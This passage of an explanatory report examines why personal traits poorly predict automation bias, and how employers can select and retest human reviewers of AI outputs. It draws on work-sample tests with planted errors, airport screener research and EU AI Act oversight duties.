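| 0.30 | .20 | 4% | about 200 |
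| 0.50 | .25 | 6% | about 120 |
| 0.80 | .32 | 10% | about 75 |

Many experiments on automation bias have had fewer than 200 participants and only a handful of cases in which the automation was wrong, so they could easily have missed a trait that affects susceptibility.

Noise also affects comparisons between groups, and *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that several papers it quotes are mistaken in saying otherwise. If experts and novices truly differ by half a standard deviation, a test with a reliability of 0.30 will show a difference of only 0.5 × √0.30, or 0.27 standard deviations. The average gap in percentage points stays the same, but noise spreads out the scores, so the gap is smaller relative to that spread.

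The meta-analyses have not solved this problem. Yu corrected for unreliable questionnaires but treated behavioural measures as perfectly reliable. If their reliability was 0.30, correcting for it would raise the correlation between trust and behaviour from .26 to .47 (.26 ÷ √0.30).

Even so, noise can't explain every weak result. Hass's students each made 100 choices, which should give each student a fairly consistent score, yet no trait detectably predicted how often they used the aid.

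### The reliability paradox

Some laboratory tasks produce a clear average effect nearly every time but rank people unreliably. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) named this problem in *The reliability paradox*. *Reliability and statistical power* uses the Stroop task as an example. People take longer to name blue ink when it spells "red" than when it spells "blue", and even a small study will show this. But the people who slow down most in one session are often not the ones who slow down most in the next.

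Experimenters judge how clear an effect is by dividing its average size by the standard deviation, so tasks in which everyone reacts alike give the clearest results. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* describes the suggestion that tasks with small differences between people became popular for this reason.

The same thing could happen in research on automation bias. Here are two invented experiments in which an aid raises people's error rates by 40 percentage points on average:

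| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of people's true tendencies | 5 points | 20 points |
| Standard deviation due to chance | 15 points | 15 points |
| Standard deviation of observed scores | 15.8 points | 25 points |
| Average effect in standard deviations | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Reliability (true variance ÷ observed variance) | 0.10 | 0.64 |

An experiment in which nearly everyone errs demonstrates automation bias better than one in which only some people do, but it can hardly show who is prone to it. For example, a false fire message fooled nearly all of Mosier and Skitka's pilots. Skitka's students differed from one another much more, so this limitation doesn't apply equally to all the classic experiments.

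The difference between two scores can be less reliable than either score, and *The reliability of the serial reaction time task* notes that researchers often blame difference scores for low reliability. Suppose people's error rates with and without an aid each have a reliability of 0.70 and correlate at 0.50. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out, the reliability of the difference is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. This is a problem because comparing people with their unaided baseline is the best way to isolate the harm that advice does.

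The problem extends beyond reaction-time tests. *Are we capturing individual differences?* reports similar results for some measures of social abilities, using tasks that covered imitation, empathy and taking another person's perspective. Redesigning the tasks may fix the problem. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, redesigned versions of standard tasks gave reliable rankings in under 100 trials each, and a similar redesign might work for automation bias. Measuring a stable trait may also take more than one session, according to *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which tested over 250 people across several days.

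### Narrow samples and broad traits

As *Can we measure individual differences in cognitive measures reliably via smartphones?* explains, similar participants also make an average effect easier to detect, but research on individual differences needs participants who vary. If a trait correlates with behaviour at .40 in the general population, the correlation will be about .21 among students whose scores on that trait have half the usual spread.

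Narrow samples probably help explain the weak results among students and specialists, but they don't explain why the nine-country aircraft survey found only a fairly small effect of AI background. An employer's shortlist is also likely to be narrow, so the weaker correlation may be more realistic for hiring.

Researchers also often use a very broad trait to predict one narrow act. Conscientiousness describes how someone behaves on thousands of occasions, from paying bills to packing a suitcase, so it is unlikely to predict well whether that person notices one wrong dose.

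Narrower measures can do better, such as self-reported reliance on a particular AI in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (*r* = .425). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which general propensity to trust did not predict reliance, and instead examines the trust people report after each case. But these measures may predict well partly because they describe behaviour that has already happened. An employer also can't collect them from someone who hasn't used the system.

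### Strong situations

Personality psychologists call a situation "strong" if it pushes nearly everyone towards the same behaviour. For example, both careful and careless drivers stop at a red light when a police car is behind them, so stopping reveals little about their personalities.

AI advice can have a similar effect. In one of the film-quiz experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with prepared AI answers. The variance of a yes/no outcome that happens with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance in declining fell from about 0.25 to 0.03, roughly an eighth of its original value. Any trait that makes people readier to admit ignorance could therefore make little difference to how often they declined when they had the AI answers.

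Patton cites Hoff and Bashir's theory that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide, or can't judge how much the automation is helping. Time limits and the effort of switching an aid on can also change how much people use it without changing how much they trust it. Circumstances can have large effects. In Shaw and Nave's study, payment and feedback together more than doubled the share of wrong answers that participants rejected.

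Strong situations do not seem to be the main reason for the weak results. If they were, traits should predict behaviour well when people have a free choice, but Hass's students were free to use the aid or not, and their traits still predicted almost nothing.

### Where the variance goes

Imagine that 200 reviewers all check the same wrong outputs from several AI systems. Whether a reviewer accepts a particular output depends partly on the reviewer, but also on the case, the system and how these combine. The shares in this table are invented:

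| Source of variance | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person | One reviewer accepts more errors than another, whatever the case or system | 8% |
| Case | A plausible wrong dose fools more reviewers than an absurd one | 30% |
| System | Reviewers accept more errors from the system that sounds surest | 12% |
| Person and case combined | A pharmacist catches wrong doses, while a clerk catches wrong dates | 15% |
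| Person and system combined | One reviewer relaxes only with a familiar system | 5% |
| Everything else, including chance | A phone rings at the wrong moment | 30% |

Consistent differences between people account for only 8% of the variance in single decisions, so a general trait can explain at most that 8%. A trait that correlates at .40 with a person's general tendency toward automation bias explains 16% of the 8%, or 1.3% of the variance in single decisions.

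An employer cares more about how many errors each reviewer accepts over many cases. Suppose all 200 reviewers check the same 50 errors from one system. The effects of case and system are then the same for everyone and drop out of the comparison. The combined effect of person and case mostly averages out, as does chance, which leaves (15 + 30) ÷ 50, or 0.9. The variance between reviewers' totals is therefore 8 + 5 + 0.9, or 13.9, and the general tendency accounts for 58% of it. The same trait now explains about 9% of the variance. (The 5 for person and system doesn't average out, because a test with one system can't show how people would treat another.)

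Studies of AI advice rarely report these shares, but they can be estimated from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right about 12 of them. They fitted a mixed model, which estimates separately how much results vary between people and between cases. Differences between cars accounted for roughly a fifth of the variance on the model's scale, and differences between people for practically none. Expertise with cars, familiarity with AI and propensity to trust did not significantly predict correct decisions.

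A simpler check leads to the same conclusion. Participants were right 64% of the time on average. If they had all been equally likely to be right, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in their scores. The actual standard deviation was 11.5 points.

However, the participants may have differed in automation bias, because the model's outcome was whether their final decisions were correct. Two people can be right equally often even if one accepts far more wrong advice, as with reviewers C and E earlier. Each participant also saw only four pieces of wrong advice, too few to measure this difference well.

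Changing the display did have a detectable effect on errors. When Mishra and colleagues added separate assessments based on the car's photographs and specifications, people rejected wrong advice in 36% of cases instead of 42%.

### Real differences without known causes

People can differ consistently even if no known trait predicts how. In the experiment with 140 radiologists, some performed better with AI and others worse, but their experience didn't predict who would improve.

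Group membership can also leave most of the variation unexplained. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on tutoring decisions. When an AI label was wrong, tutors were also wrong in 66% of cases, and online participants in 75.5%. But the standard deviation within each group appears to have been over 20 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen tutor would do better than a randomly chosen online participant only about 62 times in 100. Some of the spread is surely chance, but some may be lasting differences unrelated to being a tutor.

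Research on advice from other people offers a clearer example. In the Berlin Estimate AdjuStment Task, participants estimate how many animals are in a picture, see other people's estimates and then estimate again. *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* describes the task as a reliable measure of how much individuals use other people's estimates. Yet in *Validating the dual evolutionary foundations of political values in a US sample*, only the round of the task predicted the scores, and an earlier link with right-wing authoritarianism did not replicate. The study focused on political values, so other traits might have done better, but it suggests that measuring a behaviour reliably doesn't guarantee finding a trait that predicts it.

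### Small correlations and many decisions

A correlation of .20 may still be useful. Suppose applicants for reviewing jobs would accept 40% of an AI's wrong outputs on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and their scores on a questionnaire correlate at .20 with the share they accept. If an organisation hires the fifth of applicants with the best scores, those hires will accept about 34% on average, which is about 56 fewer errors per 1,000 wrong outputs than if it had hired at random.

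This is a good argument for a large organisation if the correlation is real and holds among its own applicants. It helps much less with a single hire, because an applicant from the best-scoring fifth would accept fewer errors than a randomly chosen applicant only about 58 times in 100.

### Traits tested after the fact

A moderator is a characteristic that changes the strength of an effect, such as a trait that makes a warning more effective for some people than for others. Researchers can easily test many moderators once they have the data. If a study runs independent tests of 20 moderators that have no real effect, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researchers report only that result, readers may mistake a chance finding for a real effect.

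Reporting only significant results also exaggerates real links, especially in small studies like the gene study.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who scored higher on AOT (which usually stands for actively open-minded thinking) judged an AI's work less accurately, with an odds ratio of 0.72. A surprising result for a single trait like this needs replication before we can conclude that open-minded people make worse reviewers.

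*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) sets a better example by reporting a test that found no clear difference. The researchers checked afterwards whether the link between people's initial confidence and their adoption of the AI's answer differed between two kinds of support, and they labelled this analysis exploratory. The odds ratio was 0.94, but with only 27 participants the plausible range ran from 0.56 to 1.59, so a real difference remains possible.

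### Weak traits or weak measurement

To find out whether personal traits have little effect on automation bias or poor measurement hides their effect, researchers would need a highly reliable behavioural test and a list of traits chosen in advance. Several hundred people of varied ages and occupations would first fill in the trait questionnaires. In two sessions some weeks apart, they would then check outputs from at least two AI systems, with enough deliberately planted errors for researchers to rank participants' susceptibility consistently.

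Suppose a trait has correlated with behaviour at .20 in tests with a reliability of .30. If a test with a reliability of .80 raised the correlation to about .33, as the attenuation formula predicts, poor measurement would have made a useful trait look weak. If the correlation stayed at .20 or fell, the trait would be a weak predictor. People's ranks might also keep changing between sessions or systems, however many errors they saw, in which case there would be no lasting general tendency for any trait to predict.

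## How to choose people to review AI decisions

The best way to choose a reviewer is to give applicants a sample of the actual work with known errors in it and count how many they catch. Questionnaires, credentials and years of service are cheaper to check, and each is of some use. It is hard to find trials in which researchers chose reviewers of AI output with such a test and then followed them on the job. The best evidence comes from airports, where psychologists have studied tests of this kind for about 20 years.

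### How airports choose screeners

Airport screeners look at an X-ray image of a bag for a few seconds and decide whether it needs a search. The X-Ray Object Recognition Test measures how well applicants do this before any training. It shows 256 images for four seconds each, half of them with a gun or a knife. Nearly everyone knows what guns and knives look like, so the test mostly measures whether people can find a shape that is rotated, half covered or in a crowded bag.

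In 2006, Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger compared screeners' test scores with their performance at the checkpoint. Airports measure that performance with threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Among 86 working screeners, test scores correlated at .41 with detection of these fake threats over 17 months. Scores on a second test, which covers all kinds of prohibited items, correlated at .54. The true value of the first correlation could plausibly be from .22 to .57, but even .22 is higher than the average correlation of .15 that Patton found between trust in an aid and use of it.

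Hardmeier and colleagues also compared 101 recruits hired with the help of the first test with 453 employees hired without it. The recruits scored about 1.6 standard deviations higher on the second test, although they had only about one year of service and the other employees averaged 9.7 years. However, the recruits were also 14 years younger on average, and the hiring method was not randomly assigned. After adjustment for age and experience, the hiring method explained 7% of the variance in scores. Even that figure is uncertain, because everyone in the older group had at least two years of service, so the groups hardly overlapped in experience. Still, the result casts some doubt on choosing reviewers by seniority.

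Shorter tests may also work. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) gave US airport officers 72 simulated bags to search on a tablet. Officers who did better on this test were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, scores on an hour of tests explained more than half of the variance in how well people found rare targets, and high scorers did not raise more false alarms.

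These tests measure how well people spot things, but not how willing they are to overrule an aid, because the aid gives no advice. Work at the German Aerospace Center is closer to AI review. *Future Ability Requirements for Human Operators in Aviation* (Hasse, Bruder and colleagues, 2009) describes an attempt to distinguish good from bad monitors of automation among future pilots and air traffic controllers by recording people's eye movements while they watched a simulated flow of traffic. *On the development of a monitoring test for selection of aviation operators* (Grasshoff and Hasse) describes later work on a selection test based on whether people gather the information they would need to take over if the automation failed.

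### Decide what the reviewer must catch

In an exercise from *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people had 20 minutes to check an automatic system's grading of student tests. Someone in that position has to decide whether to regrade a few tests properly or skim them all, and whether wrongly failing a student is worse than wrongly passing one. An employer should settle such questions before testing candidates for the reviewing job.

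The specification for the reviewer of patient summaries might say that the reviewer must catch wrong doses and missing allergies, has the original letter on a second screen and two minutes per summary, and can correct a summary without asking permission. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template for recording who the overseers are, what they must be able to do and what they are responsible for.

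This step may show that the job is impossible as designed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. If reviewers see only the finished summary, even the best applicant will miss a wrong dose that looks plausible. The employer then needs to show reviewers the letter, not hire someone else.

Credentials are most useful at this stage, because some errors are visible only to people with particular knowledge. In *Looks Fine to Me*, each participant encountered two hidden defects in code that had passed the automatic checks. Self-rated beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The percentages are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but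 they support asking applicants about programming before asking which AI tools they use.

### Build the work sample

To test people who will review an AI system's decisions, an employer can take some of the system's outputs and plant the kinds of error it is known to make. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea of planting errors to Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar monitors and factory inspectors.

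A trial run with current staff will show which errors are worth keeping in the test, since an error that everyone or no one catches doesn't help identify the better reviewers. Difficulty can vary widely between tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed the hidden defect 8% of the time in one programming task and 75% in another.

About 40 errors should be enough if every applicant gets the same ones. In the second test by Hardmeier and colleagues, the 68 images with a single prohibited item had a reliability of 0.87. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one such image would have a reliability of about 0.09, close to the 0.10 assumed in the earlier example, and 40 would have a reliability of 0.80.

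Planting errors at random is far less efficient. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. On average, a screener had to see 214 fake threats for the results to reach a reliability of 0.80, which implies a reliability of only about 0.02 for a single threat. One likely reason is that each screener saw different images, so some had an easier set than others. Most screeners also caught most of the threats, which left little room for differences between them.

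A test with 40 wrong outputs and 160 correct ones takes nearly seven hours at two minutes per output, which is too long to give to 200 applicants. The employer could first give everyone a one-hour version with six errors, then give the full test to the half who score higher. The short version would have a reliability of only about 0.38, but it would directly measure whether applicants catch errors. A questionnaire would be a worse first screen, because applicants can guess which answers the employer wants and their answers are only weakly related to their behaviour.

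Personality might matter on long shifts. *Conscientiousness protects visual search performance from the impact of fatigue* suggests that employers could consider conscientiousness when hiring. However, a seven-hour test shows who gets careless by the afternoon without relying on applicants to describe themselves honestly.

Because one output in five is wrong in this sample, the scores can rank applicants but will overstate how many errors those applicants would catch on the job.

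### Score it against unaided work

Applicants should also do some comparable cases without the AI, in a separate session. For patient summaries, they could themselves find the doses in the letters. An employer should still choose mainly by how many errors people miss when working with the AI and how often they object needlessly, because those are the mistakes that will affect its work.

Testing reviewers without the AI as well as with it helps explain why some of them miss its errors. A reviewer who gets 80% of cases right alone, but only 50% of similar cases when the AI is wrong, is being misled by its advice and might do better if they had to answer before seeing it. A reviewer who gets 50% right both times needs to learn the subject. You can't tell these two reviewers apart by their credentials or years of service.

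A log of what applicants looked at can show where their checking fails. *Looks Fine to Me* traced 71 encounters with hidden defects:

| What participants did | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory automatic test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
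| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest loss came from checks too general to reveal anything, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. An employer who only counted checks would have thought nearly everyone was diligent.

Asking applicants how well they did would not help much, because in 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

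### Set a pass mark

A pass mark based only on errors caught favours people who reject everything, so Hardmeier and colleagues scored false alarms as well as hits. An employer could require applicants to catch at least 70% of the errors and object to no more than 10% of the correct outputs. Even 10% allows a lot of false alarms. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who just meets both standards will catch 35 errors per 1,000 outputs and wrongly object to 95 correct ones.

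Setting the mark on too few errors is another common risk. Suppose that a good reviewer catches 80% of errors in the long run and a weak one catches 60%:

| | 5 errors, 4 needed to pass | 40 errors, 28 needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reviewer passes | 34% of the time | 13% of the time |
| Good reviewer fails | 26% of the time | 4% of the time |

With five errors, the test would turn away a quarter of the good reviewers and let in a third of the weak ones.

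Scores on longer tests are still somewhat imprecise. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a reliability of 0.80, an applicant's true level could plausibly be up to 13 points above or below their score. Applicants near the pass mark should therefore get a second set of cases. Buser and colleagues say a test with consequences for individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.80 and ideally above 0.90.

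One advantage of choosing reviewers by professional qualification is that an outside body has already set the standard and can defend it. But that standard probably covers doing the work rather than checking a machine that does it.

### Compare scores with catches on the job

The employer then needs to know whether people with high scores catch more errors at work. One way to find out is to plant errors in the daily outputs, as long as the software removes each one before anybody acts on it. Airports plant fake threats in X-ray images of bags. When a screener spots one, a message immediately identifies it as fake, and the screener examines the bag again without it. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that screeners also get a message when they miss one.

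Catching planted errors is still not the same as catching real ones. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, testers also tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the fake threats did better in these 1,184 covert tests. If one screener had a 79% chance of catching the smuggled item, another who scored one standard deviation higher on fake threats would have about an 85% chance. The analysis used fake threats from up to six months before or after each covert test, so it was not strictly a forecast. Screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items.

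A second person could carefully recheck a random sample of the outputs that each reviewer has approved. This is slow, but it can catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

A test can look useless after an employer has used it to hire, because the people hired all scored well on it. In *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, all the professional screeners had passed a pre-employment test, which may have narrowed the range of ability among them. If a test correlates at .50 with later performance among all applicants, the correlation among the top fifth of scorers will be about .26. An employer would need about 115 reviewers for a good chance of detecting a correlation that small.

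Few organisations have that many, so it makes sense to try the test on current reviewers before hiring with it, or to share results with other employers that use the same AI system. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) considers such studies an important part of quality assurance when it selects air traffic controllers.

### Retest

People who did well on the test may get worse at reviewing once they are in the job. Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, and a reviewer of a good AI system seldom sees an error. Reviewers may also lose skills through lack of practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. It gives no data for this, but an employer can check by repeating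 the unaided part of the test each year.

A reviewer's alertness may fade much faster than their skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the AI had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it needs replication.

Scores on planted errors can also rise without reviewers getting better at finding errors. Screeners at the airport caught a growing share of the fake threats over four years, perhaps partly because they had seen the same images before. As scores clustered near the maximum, the number of fake threats needed for a reliability of 0.70 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%, and the same should apply to planted AI errors.

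Airports often review screeners' scores every six months. Over that period, or about 120 working days, a reviewer who handles 50 outputs a day would see 180 planted errors if the employer put them in 3% of outputs. That is fewer than the 214 that screeners needed, but enough for a useful check. A major update to the AI system is also a reason to retest reviewers, including those with long service. A low score need not lead to dismissal, and EU rules for airport screeners prescribe extra training.

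### How much selection gains

If an employer hires the top 20% of a large pool of applicants, the people it hires will score 1.4 standard deviations above average on the test. Suppose applicants would accept 60% of the AI's wrong advice on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The expected rate among those hired is:

60% − (validity × 1.4 × 15 points)

A questionnaire with a validity of 0.15 would lower the rate to about 57%, and a work sample with a validity of 0.50 would lower it to about 50%. The gain shrinks quickly when the employer has fewer people to choose from:

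| Who gets the job | Wrong advice accepted, validity 0.15 | Wrong advice accepted, validity 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% of a large pool | 57% | 50% |
| Best of five applicants | 57% | 51% |
| Top half of a large pool | 58% | 54% |
| All but the bottom 20% | 59% | 57% |

The 0.50 is optimistic. It is similar to the airport figures, but those are for finding weapons without advice. Nobody has shown that a test can predict resistance to wrong AI advice equally well over months of work.

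Changing the task has produced larger gains in experiments. When Shaw and Nave paid people and gave them feedback, acceptance of a chatbot's wrong answers fell from 80% to 58%. Skitka's short explanation of automation errors cut obedience to wrong instructions from 64% to 43%. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier solutions. Some of that improvement may have come from practice.

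Small changes to the procedure may help too, such as a button for withdrawing the last approval, which would be easy to add. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff found that when targets are rare, people respond faster and miss many of them, but miss far fewer if they can correct a hasty response.

All these gains come from short experiments, and feedback might stop working after a few weeks. The experiments also started from different error rates, so their gains aren't strictly comparable with the 10 points from selection. But a better procedure helps every reviewer, including those already in the job, and doesn't require five applicants for each post. Most employers should therefore improve the task first, as their main defence, and then choose people who do it well.

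### Who the test excludes

A strict pass mark can turn a modest difference in average scores between groups into a large relative difference in pass rates. Suppose people over 55 score half a standard deviation lower on average than younger applicants. A mark that passes 20% of the younger group will pass only 9% of the older one, while a mark that passes 80% of the younger group will pass 63% of the older one.

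A difference of this kind may reflect how well people would do the job. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports some evidence of a modest decline with age among screeners, which years of practice don't make up for. The difference may also come from the test. A one-minute limit penalises slow readers unfairly if the job allows three minutes, and cases full of local idioms penalise people who grew up elsewhere, even if they would catch every wrong dose.

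The employer should match the test's time limits and language to the job, and compare pass rates by age, sex and origin. It should also check whether people from different groups with the same score catch equally many errors at work. If older reviewers catch more than their scores predict, the test underrates them.

The airport study shows why employers need to keep records of everyone who applies. Men made up 70% of the recruits hired with the X-ray test, but only 31% of the colleagues hired without it. The test may have favoured men, or more men may have applied that year, and employers can't tell which from figures on the hired groups alone.

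Choosing reviewers by age or nationality would be worse than using any of these tests, and rejecting people on those grounds is illegal in many countries.

### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Under the EU amendments of July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

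The Act does not prescribe a test of competence. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. Official technical standards could eventually be more specific, but the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one as published, on quality management.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of showing that oversight works. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI too much. A reviewer could satisfy that item and still approve every wrong dose. The auditor could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set period, and record whether they detect bad outputs and correctly override them. This is close to the work sample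 described here.

Langer and colleagues warn that such tests are expensive, need people trained in research methods and may not carry over from one setting to another. People also disagree about whether some outputs are errors, such as a ranking of job applicants that may be unfair. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for example by running a test when the checklist leaves doubt. A small employer could use a checklist for routine decisions and a work sample for the few where a missed error would seriously harm someone.
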